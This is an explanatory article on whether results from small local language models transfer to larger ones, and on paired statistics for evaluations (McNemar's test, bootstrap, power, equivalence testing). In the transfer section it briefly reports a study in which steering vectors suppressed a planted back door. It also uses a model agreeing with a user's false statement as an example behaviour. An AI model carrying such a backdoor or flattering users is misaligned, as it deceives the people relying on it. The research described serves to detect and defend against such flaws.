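# Small local models as stand-ins for larger models in evaluations

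## What it means to test a small model in place of a large one

Researchers who study language models often run an experiment on a small model that fits on their own computer, then apply the result to a much larger one. The small model is the surrogate, and the larger model is the target. Experiments on the largest models have become too expensive for most groups, and *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) lists experiments on cheaper stand-ins among the main ways the field copes with this expense.

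Suppose a researcher has two versions of an instruction, prompt A and prompt B, and 200 questions with known answers. On her laptop, she tests a model with 8 billion parameters on all 200 questions, once with each prompt. The model gets 124 right with prompt A and 122 with prompt B. She concludes that the choice of prompt makes no difference, and tells a colleague who works with a frontier model (one of the most capable models of the day, which usually runs only on its developer's servers) not to bother comparing them.

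Her advice rests on two inferences. The first is that, because the two prompts did equally well on the 200 questions, they work equally well on the small model for questions of this sort in general. The second is that the frontier model will respond to the two prompts as the small model did. Either inference can be wrong when the other is right, and they need different evidence.

### From the questions to the small model

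The 200 questions are her test set, the fixed collection of items (questions or tasks) on which she scores a model. The two prompts are her conditions. The effect is the difference between one model's scores under two conditions, here 62% minus 61%, or one percentage point.

Another 200 questions of the same kind would have given a somewhat different figure. A confidence interval is a range computed from the data by a method that covers the true value in a stated share of repeated samples, usually 95%. If switching prompts changed 40 of her 200 answers from right to wrong or the reverse, the 95% interval for her effect runs from about −5 to +7 points. Her data are therefore consistent with prompt A being 7 points better on this model, a difference many people would care about. Power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a stated size if that effect exists. With the same 40 changed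 answers, her test would have about a one in six chance of detecting a true effect of 3 points.

This matters only because she wants to draw conclusions beyond her own 200 questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from accuracy across the wider universe of similar questions. NIST, the US standards institute that published the report, warns that the two may differ meaningfully and that evaluators must calculate them differently. Saying that the prompts work equally well on this model goes beyond the recorded difference of two answers on these 200 questions, because it is also a claim about questions that nobody has asked yet.

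### From the small model to the large one

Transfer is the holding of a surrogate's result, in some stated respect, on the target. König and colleagues give a compact way to write the problem down. They call everything controllable about a model's training its recipe, ψ, and define the effect of a change *a* on an outcome *y* as

τ(a, y; ψ) = E[y(a) | ψ] − E[y(∅) | ψ],

the average outcome with the change minus the average outcome without it. The small model has a recipe of its own, ψ′. An experiment on the small model estimates τ under ψ′, and the researcher wants τ under ψ. König and colleagues borrow two terms from the social sciences here: statistical validity, for the reliability of an estimate from a finite sample, and external validity, for the step from ψ′ to ψ. They have changes to training in mind, such as a new learning rate or an added data source, but the same form fits a change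 of prompt.

A better experiment on the laptop cannot settle whether the result holds for the frontier model. With 20,000 questions instead of 200, the researcher's interval would shrink tenfold, to well under a point on either side. That would give her a much more precise estimate of τ under ψ′ but no new information about the frontier model. König and colleagues argue that, for small training runs, experiments on the proxies alone cannot establish that results carry across scale, so someone has to check at the larger scale. Their proxies are trained by a scaled-down version of the target's recipe, whereas a small model downloaded from one company and a frontier model served by another differ in training data and design as well as in size.

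Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025) are much more optimistic. In *Position*, they argue that safety methods found on small models reliably transfer to far larger ones, and they want regulators to make each frontier developer release a small "analog" of its largest model, with 0.5% to 5% of the parameters. Their leading evidence concerns steering vectors, directions added to a model's internal activity to change its behaviour. In one experiment they cite, a vector learned on a model with half a billion parameters suppressed a planted back door. When the experimenters transferred it to models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, the back door's trigger rate in those models fell from nearly 100% to under 5%. In another experiment, vectors from models with 1 or 3 billion parameters worked in one with 8 billion.

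Transfer did occur in these cases, but the largest target was the same size as the model on the researcher's laptop. Both methods also required fitting a translation between the two models' internals, which an outsider cannot do without access to those internals. The proposed analogs would be trained on the same data as the target and on its outputs, so even if the proposal is right about them, the case for an unrelated small model is weaker.

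### Small models, open weights and local running

A language model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a program that uses them to compute text. Training sets the values of the parameters, and an "8-billion-parameter model" has 8 billion of them. If anyone with suitable hardware can download and run the trained parameters, the model is open-weight. The OECD's *Balancing innovation transparency and risk in open weight models* uses the term the same way. Running a model locally means running it on one's own machine. A free program such as llama.cpp or Ollama loads the file from disk, and the questions and answers stay on the computer.

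Gemma 4 E4B is one current model that fits the researcher's case. It is the second smallest in a family that Google DeepMind publishes in five sizes under a permissive licence. It has 8 billion parameters, although the "4" in its name refers to the 4.5 billion "effective" ones left after subtracting large look-up tables. Memory is the main constraint on running it. Google says it needs 17.9 GB at the usual precision of 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter, which is more than many laptops have. Quantisation, which stores the parameters at lower numerical precision, reduces this to 4.5 GB at 4 bits. The text that the model is processing takes additional memory. Quantisation also changes the model slightly, so a researcher who downloads a quantised copy has a surrogate that already differs from the published original.

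Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) announced a larger model on 20 November. Inkling 2 Mini has 26.4 billion parameters, most of them stored at 4 bits from the outset, and takes about 20 GB. The company's staff ran it offline on a MacBook Pro with 48 GB of memory, and Ollama's *inkling-2-mini* page recommends a Mac with at least 32 GB.

Inkling 2 Mini also shows that a model's size can be measured in more than one way. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only 3.4 billion of its 26.4 billion parameters for each token (a word or piece of a word). The company counts 5.4 billion active parameters per token because the model passes each token through its middle layers three times. A model's total parameter count determines how much memory it needs, and its active count roughly determines how much computation it does.

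At the other end, the same company's Inkling has about a trillion parameters, according to Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines*. At 16 bits per parameter, its weights take up about two terabytes, which is far too much for any laptop, whether or not the weights are open. König and colleagues observe that developers routinely keep the parameter counts of proprietary frontier models secret. Someone generalizing from a laptop model to one of these models often cannot say how much larger it is.

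There are still good reasons to work with small models. The most obvious is that a local model has no per-token fee, so a student can repeat an experiment a hundred times. Open weights also give access to the internals. The steering experiments above needed to read and alter activity inside the model, which a commercial service that returns only text does not allow. Running a model locally also keeps data private, which matters to people who work with medical records and to anyone whose unpublished test questions might otherwise end up in a later model's training data. Finally, another group can rerun an experiment on the identical downloaded file years later, whereas a developer may update or withdraw a hosted model at any time. These reasons explain why people would like results to transfer to larger models, but they have no bearing on whether the results do.

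### What might transfer

Whether a small model "predicts" a large one depends on what it has to predict. From the most demanding to the least:

1. The absolute score: the small model answers 70% of the questions correctly, and so does the large one.
2. The size of an effect: prompt A gains 4 points over prompt B on both models.
3. The sign of an effect: prompt A beats prompt B on both, by 4 points on the small model and by 1 on the large.
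4. The ranking of several options: of eight prompts, the ones near the top on the small model are near the top on the large one, with some reshuffling.
5. The existence of a behaviour: the small model sometimes agrees with a user's false statement, and the large one sometimes does too.

Absolute scores do not, in general, carry over from a small model to a larger one. Google DeepMind reports that its Gemma 4 E4B model scores 69.4% on MMLU Pro, a set of exam-style questions, while the 31-billion-parameter model in the same family scores 85.2%. On the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition, the scores are 42.5% and 89.2%. The gap is 16 points on one test and 47 on the other, so adding a fixed correction to the small model's score would not give the larger model's.

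Rankings come lower in the list because people usually want only a good option from near the top and can accept a few adjacent options in the wrong order. Exact agreement on a ranking of eight prompts is a stricter requirement than agreement on the sign of one difference, because the sign of every pairwise difference must match.

A behaviour seen in the small model is at least a reason to look for it in the large one. Failing to find it in the small model is a poor reason to rule it out in the large one, because some abilities appear only above a certain scale. König and colleagues point out that proxies below that scale cannot reveal them.

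The claim made by the researcher with the two prompts belongs near the top of the list, though it may seem modest to her because she reports no effect. When she says "It makes no difference on the large model either," she is claiming that the effect has a particular size, about zero, on both models. Agreement in sign would not be enough to support this, and a ranking doesn't help her colleague when the two options are tied.

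### Three comparisons

With two models and two conditions there are four scores, and one can compare them in three ways that are easy to mistake for one another. The blog post *What a Local LLM Can Do in 2026* (2026) has numbers small enough to follow by hand. Its author ran three sizes of Gemma 4 on a MacBook with "thinking", the writing of private notes before an answer, switched off and on. All three models faced the same 87 checks, among them tool calls, small programming tasks and questions about screenshots. For the smallest and the largest of the three, the numbers of checks passed were:

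| | Thinking off | Thinking on | Effect of thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 80 | 82 | +2 |
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 84 | 80 | −4 |
| Larger minus smaller | +4 | −2 | −6 |

Differences of this size on 87 checks could easily be noise, so the table only illustrates the arithmetic and doesn't prove anything about thinking.

The top row compares two conditions on one model, as the researcher did with her two prompts. If E4B had passed 80 checks in both conditions, that would have suggested that thinking makes little difference to E4B on such checks, though the small test set would have made this uncertain. The result would not have shown whether thinking makes a difference to the larger model.

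Each of the first two columns compares two models under one condition. "No difference" here means that the small model does the task as well as the large one in that condition. This result doesn't justify using the small model as a stand-in for everything else, though people sometimes assume it does, because two models can score the same under prompt A but differently under prompt B. An effect can also transfer between models with very different scores. For example, a model that scores 50% and another that scores 80% may each gain 3 points from the same change of prompt.

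*Utility-Oriented Visual Evidence Selection for Multimodal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses models with 3 and 7 billion parameters as surrogates for a 72-billion-parameter model, ranking pieces of visual evidence by how much they would help answer a question. It reports the hit rate, which is the share of top-ranked pieces that belong to a known correct set. On one dataset, the small models came close to the large one. On the other, scores rose with model size while the trends stayed similar. The paper concludes that the surrogates' rankings transfer. These results are encouraging for anyone who only needs to pick good evidence with less compute. But two models can reach the same hit rate by picking different images, so similar hit rates are weaker support for a shared ranking than a direct comparison of the rankings would be.

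The bottom right cell compares the effect on one model with the effect on the other. Write S for the small model's score and L for the large one's, with subscripts for the conditions, and the quantity is

(L_B − L_A) − (S_B − S_A).

In the table it is −4 − 2 = −6. A value of zero would mean that the change moves both models by the same amount, which could itself be zero. Of the three comparisons, only this one tests whether an effect transfers. Someone who cares only about the direction of the effect needs only the two brackets to have the same sign. They have opposite signs in the blog's totals, where the small model passed two more checks with thinking and the large model passed four fewer.

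This comparison requires running both conditions on the target model, which the researcher hoped to avoid. Nobody will do that for every pair of prompts, but researchers can do it for a range of changes and models, record how often the small model's result held and in what respect, and rely on that record when they have only a small model's result. The recorded cases have to resemble the new one, since a hundred successful predictions about learning rates would be weak evidence about prompts.

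## How to read a paired comparison on a shared test set

Suppose the researcher with the two prompts extends her test set from 200 questions to 500 and runs her 8-billion-parameter model on all of them, once with each prompt. Each question falls into one of four groups, which she can count in a two-by-two table:

| | Right under B | Wrong under B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right under A | 265 | 40 | 305 |
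| Wrong under A | 30 | 165 | 195 |
| Total | 295 | 205 | 500 |

The totals give the two scores, 61% with prompt A and 59% with prompt B. The inner cells show that the model was right with one prompt and wrong with the other on 70 questions, a count you can't get from the scores alone. Statisticians call these questions discordant, and the uncertainty of the 2-point difference depends mostly on how many there are.

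### The difference and its standard error

Write b for the number of items right only under A, c for the number right only under B, and n for the number of items in all. Give each item a value of +1 if it is right only under A, −1 if it is right only under B, and 0 otherwise. The values add up to b − c, so their average is

(b − c)/n = (40 − 30)/500 = 0.02,

or 2 percentage points.

A standard error estimates how much such an average would typically vary from one random sample of items to another. It comes from the variance of the item values, which is the average of their squares minus the square of their average. The squares are 1 for the b + c discordant items and 0 for the rest, so the variance is (b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)². Dividing by n gives the variance of the average, and the square root of that is the standard error:

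SE = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

In the example, the standard error is √(70 − 0.2)/500, or 1.67 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, from about −1.3 to +5.3 points. She still doesn't know which prompt is better on this model, and A could be 5 points ahead.

The 430 items on which the prompts agree enter the formula only through n. The discordance rate, the share of items the model gets right under only one of the two prompts, is 70/500, or 14%. Because (b − c)²/n is usually tiny, the standard error is close to the square root of the discordance rate divided by n. The comparison is therefore more precise when switching prompts changes few of the model's results than when it changes many, even if the scores are the same.

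### Why pairing helps

If the researcher had used a different set of 500 questions for each prompt, she would have had to combine two standard errors, 2.18 points for A and 2.20 for B. The square root of the sum of their squares is 3.10 points, which is the standard error of the difference and gives an interval of about ±6.1 points instead of ±3.3. She would get the same wider interval if she used one set of questions but analysed the two runs as if they were independent.

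The gain from pairing comes from the last term in

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B).

For a single item in the example, the variance of the difference between the two results is 0.238 + 0.242 − 2 × 0.170 = 0.140. The covariance, 0.170, is the share of items right under both prompts (0.53) minus the share expected if the two results were unrelated (0.61 × 0.59, or 0.36). It is positive because a question that is hard for the model with one prompt is usually hard with the other. Subtracting one result from the other cancels this shared difficulty. Getting the same precision with separate question sets would take about 1,720 questions per prompt.

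Much of current practice goes back to Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), which brought these formulas together for language models. Miller, who works at Anthropic, recommends analysing item-by-item differences whenever two models or prompts share a test set. In one invented example, a model called Galleon loses to a rival by 3.1 and 2.7 points on two benchmarks and wins by 2.5 points on a third. Only the confidence interval for the win excludes zero. The benchmark Galleon wins has 5,000 questions, while one of the others has 164 and the other has 250 problems that each appear in several languages.

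Pairing helps more when the two sides are more alike. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) considers two models that each solve about half of HumanEval's 164 programming problems. The difference between their scores must reach 11 points for its confidence interval to exclude zero without pairing, but only about 8 with it. Across very many model pairs, Wang found that the standard error of a paired difference is usually close to that of one model's score. This approximation is useful when a publication gives only the scores. In the researcher's case it would give 2.2 points, somewhat more than the 1.67 she gets from her table. One model given two similar prompts will often agree with itself more than two different models agree with each other.

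### McNemar's test and the paired bootstrap

A significance test produces a p-value, the probability of a result at least as lopsided as the one observed if the two conditions were equally good. For right-or-wrong scores the usual choice is the test that Quinn McNemar published in 1947. If the prompts were equally good, each discordant item would be as likely to favour A as B, like a coin toss. McNemar's statistic is

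χ² = (b − c)²/(b + c) = 100/70 = 1.43,

and comparing it with the chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom gives p = 0.23. A 40–30 split is thus quite ordinary for two equally good prompts.

The test has several versions, but the choice between them rarely matters unless the result is borderline. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses a continuity correction, which subtracts 1 from the gap between b and c before squaring it and would give p = 0.28 here. The exact version calculates the coin-toss probability directly and also gives 0.28. The mid-p version counts only half the probability of the observed split and gives 0.24. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) prefers the mid-p and uncorrected versions to the exact one, which is too cautious. In simulations with 500 items, *Resolution Diagnostics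 for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) found that the exact and corrected versions detected a true difference about 76% of the time, against 79% for the mid-p and uncorrected versions.

McNemar's p-value depends only on b and c. A 40–30 split gives the same p-value on 5,000 items as on 500, although the difference is 0.2 points on 5,000 items and 2 points on 500. A p-value without an interval therefore doesn't show how large the difference is.

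The paired bootstrap estimates the interval by simulation. A computer draws 500 items at random from the researcher's 500, with replacement, so some items appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps the two results for each item together, calculates the difference between the prompts, and repeats this perhaps 10,000 times. The middle 95% of those differences is the interval. In this example, it would be nearly identical to the one from the formula. The bootstrap is more useful for graded scores, such as marks from 0 to 1, because McNemar's test is unsuitable for them.

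Drawing the items separately for each side of the comparison would discard the pairing and make a difference harder to detect. Wang shows this by comparing two training runs of a model on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks. An unpaired bootstrap could not separate the runs, but with pairing the difference was 1.7 standard errors. It rose to 3.5 when Wang also averaged each task's result over five successive checkpoints (saved copies of the model in training).

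### Overlapping intervals

Publications often give a separate interval for each score, and readers check whether the intervals overlap. In the example, A's interval runs from 56.7% to 65.3% and B's from 54.7% to 63.3%, so they mostly overlap. If the four cells had instead been 293 right under both, 12 right only under A, 2 right only under B and 193 wrong under both, the scores would still be 61% and 59%, and the separate intervals would be the same. But the paired interval would run from 0.5 to 3.5 points, and the exact McNemar test would give p = 0.013. Readers can't tell the two cases apart by checking for overlap, because the separate intervals depend only on how many items each model got right in total.

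If the two separate 95% intervals do not overlap, the paired 95% interval for the difference excludes zero, because the standard error of a difference is never larger than the sum of the two separate standard errors.

*Medical Specialty Prediction from Bangla Patient Narratives* (2026) compares two commercial models, Gemini and Grok, on assigning the same 546 patient descriptions to medical specialties. Their separate confidence intervals overlapped. One model was right on 17 descriptions that the other got wrong, and wrong on 6 that the other got right. McNemar's test on those counts gives p = 0.035, which was not significant after correction for the study's other comparisons.

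Wang argues that no single error bar per model works for every comparison in a ranking. Two versions of the same model may agree on nearly every item while both differ widely from a third model, so the comparisons need different error bars. Publishing item-level results lets readers make the comparison they need.

### What the interval covers

The researcher's interval applies to other questions of the same kind, asked of this model with the same two prompts and settings. It assumes, as Miller does, that her 500 questions are a random sample of all such questions. If they are all about school physics, the interval covers only school physics. Like her first interval, it does not cover the effect on other models, which a later section discusses.

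The interval does include one source of variation besides the choice of items. Language models usually pick each token partly at random, so a model may answer the same question differently on a second run. Wang calls this "prediction noise" and uses "data noise" for the variation from the choice of items. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), Anthropic's Opus 5 took a group of 18 flawed problems twice with the same prompt. Its count was 9 the first time and 8 the second, but its verdicts matched on only 11 of the 18 problems. Some of the researcher's 70 discordant items may likewise come from prediction noise rather than from the prompts.

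Her interval allows for this, because chance changes add to b and c just as real ones do. People sometimes run the whole test several times and report the spread of the scores instead, but that captures only the prediction noise. A model that always gave the same answers would show no spread, however few questions the test had.

### Repeated answers to a few items

Sampling several answers to each item and averaging them reduces prediction noise. Miller calculates that if item difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to certain success, four answers per item halve the variance of a score, but no number of answers can reduce it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of items.

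Counting repeated answers as new items makes the standard error too small. With 50 items, 10 answers each and the same even spread of difficulty, treating the answers as 500 independent results gives a standard error of 2.2 points for the model's score. The correct calculation averages the ten answers to each item and uses the 50 averages, which gives 4.5 points. A paired comparison likewise needs one averaged difference per item.

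Some researchers set the sampling temperature to zero, so that the model always picks its most likely next token. Miller advises against doing this just to shrink the error bars, because it changes the model's behaviour and can increase the variation between items. In one of Miller's true-or-false examples, the variance between items triples because items the model got right only some of the time become certain successes or certain failures.

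### Related items

The formulas above also assume that the items are independent. Many test sets break this assumption by asking several questions about one passage or by generating variants of one problem. If the model misunderstands the passage, it may get all the questions wrong, so five questions about one passage provide less information than five unrelated ones.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect of drawing problems from fewer templates using GSM-Symbolic, which generates school mathematics problems from templates by changing details such as the numbers. A small model's score on 100 problems from 100 templates had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across draws. With 10 variants from each of 10 templates, still 100 problems, the standard deviation was 9.2 points. The ordinary 95% intervals stayed the same width, but the share containing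 the true score fell from 99% to 51%.

The usual correction is the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of items per group and ρ is the correlation between items in the same group. The standard error grows by its square root. For a paired comparison, ρ must be the correlation between the differences, not between the scores. A group of very hard items does no harm if the model fails it under both prompts, but a group on which prompt A happens to work well does. If the researcher's 500 questions were 100 templates with five variants each, and ρ for the differences were 0.3, the design effect would be 2.2 and her interval would widen to about −2.9 to +6.9 points.

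With enough groups, an analyst can estimate the correction from the data, using either a clustered standard error, which adds up the products of deviations within each group, or a bootstrap that draws whole groups instead of single items. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that the clustered standard error of a score was about three times the ordinary one. These methods also fail when there are few groups. When Qiu drew 40 tasks from two software repositories, intervals from a bootstrap over repositories covered the true score only 53% of the time. Widening the ordinary intervals with a ρ estimated from earlier results raised coverage to 94% or more.

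### Small test sets

The figure of 1.96 standard errors comes from the normal distribution, which the central limit theorem (CLT) justifies as an approximation for averages over many items. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested this approximation on simulated test sets of 3 to 100 items. At 100 items, nominal 95% intervals for one model's score contained the true value 92.5% of the time, and coverage was worse on smaller sets. The simulated models' true scores were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, so the 92.5% is an average that includes very high and very low scores, where the approximation is poorest.

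The bootstrap did no better than the normal approximation on small sets. For a single score, Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, a formula designed for proportions, or a Bayesian interval. For paired comparisons, they recommend a Bayesian method that models the correlation between the two sides. Miller considers the normal approximation sufficient when there are many questions. Bowyer and colleagues don't dispute this, but they decline to say how many questions are needed for it to be safe.

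In a paired comparison, the number of discordant items matters more than the size of the test set. With 500 items, of which 4 are right only under A and none only under B, the formula gives an interval from 0.02 to 1.58 points, which just excludes zero. But the exact McNemar test, which treats the 4 discordant items like coin tosses that all came up heads, gives p = 0.125, which is not strong evidence. If there are no discordant items, the formula gives an interval of zero width, as though the two prompts were certain to be equivalent. Software often switches methods when discordant items are scarce. For example, Chandrahas's *evalci* (2026), a free Python library for comparing evaluation results, uses the exact test when there are fewer than 25.

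### Many comparisons at once

Eight prompts make 28 pairs. If all eight prompts are equally good, testing each pair at the 5% level will produce 1.4 false differences on average. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) reports simulations of four equally good models on 400 shared questions. At least one of the six pairs differed significantly in 19% of the simulations.

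The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies every p-value by the number of tests. In the simulation, it brought false alarms down to 4%. Holm's method is less strict and multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. The comparison of Gemini and Grok was one of four in its study, and Holm's method raised its p-value from 0.035 to 0.104.

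Mandujano Reyes recommends starting with one overall test of whether there are any differences at all. It uses a model of the scores in which the score s of model m on item i is

s = μ + α(m) + δ(i) + γ(i, m),

where μ is the overall average, α is the advantage of the model, δ is the easiness of the item, and γ is what remains. Including δ does for many models what pairing does for two, and with only two models the analysis reduces to the paired one. If the overall test finds a difference, corrected comparisons of the pairs follow. For right-or-wrong scores, Mandujano Reyes advises checking the result with a rank-based test. The same approach works for several prompts on one model.

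The method supported few firm conclusions when applied to six open-weight models with about 6 or 7 billion parameters, on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro. The models scored between 23.8% and 29.1%. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction, and three did afterwards.

A correction for multiple comparisons has to count every comparison the researcher made, including the ones she does not report. Otherwise she can try 28 pairs and publish only the best one, with a p-value that looks convincing. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, for example, reports 40 tests that each compare two prompts on the same items. It gives p-values corrected for all 40 tests and, separately, for the 28 that were fixed in writing before the main data collection.

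### How often published differences hold up

Kotawala applied the paired analysis to two sets of public leaderboard data. The first covered five open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on four benchmarks, giving 40 comparisons. Kotawala classed 11 of them as unresolved, including all seven with a gap of 2 points or less. No comparison with a gap above 5 points was unresolved. The second set covered the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions. Four of the nine gaps between neighbours in that ranking were unresolved.

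A gap is "unresolved" if it is smaller than about 2.8 standard errors, the size that a test would have an 80% chance of detecting (the next section explains this threshold). An unresolved gap can therefore still have a p-value below 0.05. For example, the eighth and ninth models on MMLU-Pro had 787 and 684 discordant items in their favour, which gives p = 0.007, but their gap is one of the four unresolved ones. Only three of the nine gaps are not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

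The count rises from four to six when Kotawala treats the 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro as groups of related questions. The fourth model led the fifth by 6.6 points, nearly 15 ordinary standard errors, but much of that lead came from particular subjects. With Kotawala's design effect of 31.5, the same lead is about 2.6 standard errors, just under the threshold. The fifth model's lead over the sixth falls from 4.0 standard errors to 1.6.

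Whether six is the right count depends on what the ranking is supposed to show. The correction makes sense if the 14 subjects stand for a wider range of subjects that the test might have included. If any new version of the test would have the same subjects in the same proportions, differences between subjects add no uncertainty of this kind, and four is closer. Qiu shows this on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. The problems seemed strongly clustered when grouped by subject and difficulty, but the extra variation disappeared once every draw had the same mix of subjects and difficulty levels. Kotawala presents the corrected count as a sensitivity analysis, and other ways of grouping the questions gave counts from five to nine.

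Miller's sample-size formula assumes a paired analysis, as Miller states, and its variance term subtracts twice the covariance between the two models. With one answer per item, it is the same as Kotawala's own formula. Kotawala also claims that paired tests need far fewer items than Miller's formula implies, with a median ratio of 2.15 across the 40 comparisons, but this claim misreads the formula as unpaired. The ratio is still a reasonable estimate of how much pairing reduces the required sample size compared with a truly unpaired calculation, and the mistake does not affect the counts of unresolved pairs.

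## Why finding no difference does not show that there is none

The researcher's 500 questions gave prompt A a lead of 2 points, with p = 0.23 and a 95% confidence interval from −1.3 to +5.3. The difference is not statistically significant, but this doesn't show that the prompts perform the same. It is easy to slip from the first claim to the second in a write-up. A p-value of 0.23 is unremarkable if the prompts are equally good, and also if they really differ but 500 questions were too few to reveal it.

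Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “non-significant” results*, count treating a non-significant result as showing no effect among the most widespread misreadings in the scientific literature. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, searched one psychology journal for the words "no effect" and found them in 108 articles. In almost all of them, the conclusion came from a non-significant test.

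### The smallest effect a test would usually detect

The researcher's test counts a difference as statistically significant when the observed difference is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. Over many sets of 500 questions, the observed differences would form a bell curve centered on the true difference, with a standard deviation of one standard error. The power of the test is the share of that curve that lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero.

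In a bell curve, 80% of the area lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below the centre. For 80% power, δ must therefore be 0.84 standard errors beyond the line, or 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors from zero. This is the minimum detectable effect (MDE), the smallest true difference that the test set would detect with the stated power. The standard error is close to √(D/n), where D is the discordance rate and n the number of items, so

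MDE = 2.80 × √(D/n).

With D = 14% and n = 500, the MDE is 4.7 points. A true effect of 2 points would centre the curve only 1.2 standard errors from zero, with 22% of it beyond the line. So if prompt A really is 2 points better on this model, a test like hers will miss the difference nearly four times in five. Her first test, with 200 questions and 40 changed answers, had an MDE of about 9 points.

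The table gives the MDE in percentage points for other cases.

| Discordance rate | 200 items | 500 items | 2,000 items | 10,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.4 | 2.8 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| 14% | 7.4 | 4.7 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| 30% | 10.9 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 1.5 |

Halving the minimum detectable effect takes four times as many items. A researcher would need about 2,750 items to have 80% power to detect a 2-point effect at a discordance rate of 14%. Kotawala tested the formula on three pairs of real models by repeatedly drawing samples of the prescribed size from their item-level results. McNemar's test detected the difference in about 80% of the draws, which matches the intended power.

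### Power calculated from the observed effect

The result of a power calculation is meaningful only if the effect size it uses comes from outside the data. If the researcher decided beforehand that 2 points was the smallest difference worth acting on, then 22% is the chance that her test would detect a true difference of that size. But some statistical packages also print "observed power", which treats the difference found in the data as the true one. She also found a difference of 2 points, so her observed power is 22% as well.

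Hoenig and Heisey (2001), in *The Abuse of Power*, showed that observed power adds nothing to the p-value. If a difference is 1.2 standard errors from zero, for example, that number determines both the p-value and the observed power. In any experiment, a result with p = 0.05 has an observed power of about 50%, and a larger p-value always goes with a lower observed power. A non-significant result therefore cannot have high observed power, yet Hoenig and Heisey found articles in 19 applied journals that recommended power calculations of this or a similar kind after an experiment.

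Using observed power to interpret a null result gets the evidence backwards. If the 70 discordant questions had split 35–35, the observed difference would be zero and the observed power would be 5%, the lowest possible value. With a 43–27 split, A would lead by 3.2 points, p would be 0.06 and the observed power would be 48%. If higher observed power made a null result more convincing, the 43–27 split would be better evidence that the prompts are equal than the 35–35 split.

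The blog Replication Index has long complained that people stretch this criticism too far. Its post *The Abuse of Hoenig and Heisey* (2016) agrees that observed power is usually uninformative for a single test. Another, *The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations* (2026), objects to treating every power analysis done after data collection as suspect while accepting any done before it. That objection seems right. The researcher may calculate her MDE after the test, even using the discordance rate she observed, as long as she does not take the effect size from the same data.

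Kotawala also uses the observed gap, and counts a leaderboard gap as "resolved" if it is at least 2.80 standard errors. Kotawala acknowledges that for a single pair of models, this threshold adds nothing to what the p-value already shows. A result that only just reaches significance, at 1.96 standard errors, always comes from about half the items that the threshold requires, since (1.96/2.80)² is 0.49. That is useful for planning a larger benchmark, but an unresolved gap is not evidence that two models are equal.

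### High power with a non-significant result

A non-significant result doesn't show that the difference is smaller than 2 points, even if the researcher chose that threshold in advance and collected enough questions for 80% power to detect a difference of that size. This approach is still much better than relying on observed power.

Suppose she runs 2,750 questions and finds 385 discordant ones, 210 in favour of A and 175 in favour of B. Prompt A leads by 1.3 points, with p = 0.07. Her test had the planned power, and the result is not significant. But the observed difference is closer to 2 points than to zero, and the 95% interval runs from −0.1 to +2.7, so she can't rule out an effect of 2 points.

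A power analysis describes how a test would perform on average, before the result is known. Afterwards, the confidence interval shows which effects are compatible with the data, and these may include effects that the test had a high chance of detecting. In an example from Hoenig and Heisey, the interval runs from −0.01 to 4.01, so the test did not reject zero. The interval includes 4, even though the test would have had a 97% chance of rejecting zero if the true value were 4. The minimum detectable effect (MDE) is also not an upper limit on the true effect. The researcher's original 500 questions had an MDE of 4.7 points, but the interval extends to 5.3.

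Comparing MDEs can also mislead, because a smaller MDE does not always make a null result more convincing. If only 30 of the 500 questions had been discordant, split 20–10, A would still lead by 2 points, and the MDE would fall from 4.7 to 3.1 points. But p would also fall, from 0.23 to 0.07, so the evidence for a difference would be stronger.

The psychologist Jacob Cohen defended the power argument in 1988, saying that a researcher who finds no significant difference with a test that has 80% power to detect some effect can reject that effect with a 20% risk of error. Hoenig and Heisey reply that this ignores the experiment's result, because the risk is 20% whether the observed difference was zero or just short of significance. Even if Cohen is right, 20% is four times the 5% risk that researchers usually accept when they claim that a difference exists.

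More data make the problem worse. With 50,000 questions and the same discordance rate, a lead of 0.4 points would be significant, so an evaluator could not use the power argument to claim equivalence. But the 95% interval would run from 0.1 to 0.7 points, which is excellent evidence that the difference is below 2. With 2,750 questions, the evaluator could use the argument to claim equivalence for any lead up to 1.4 points. Hoenig and Heisey, following the statistician Donald Schuirmann, point out that with a sensible test, equivalence should become easier to show as measurement improves.

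### Testing for equivalence

To show that a difference is small, one has to reject the possibility that it is large. The researcher first fixes an equivalence margin M, the largest difference that would still count as too small to matter. She then makes two one-sided tests, a procedure known as TOST. One tests whether she can reject a true difference of −M or lower, and the other whether she can reject a true difference of +M or higher. She concludes that the difference lies inside the margin only if both tests reject:

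(observed difference + M)/SE > 1.645 and (observed difference − M)/SE < −1.645.

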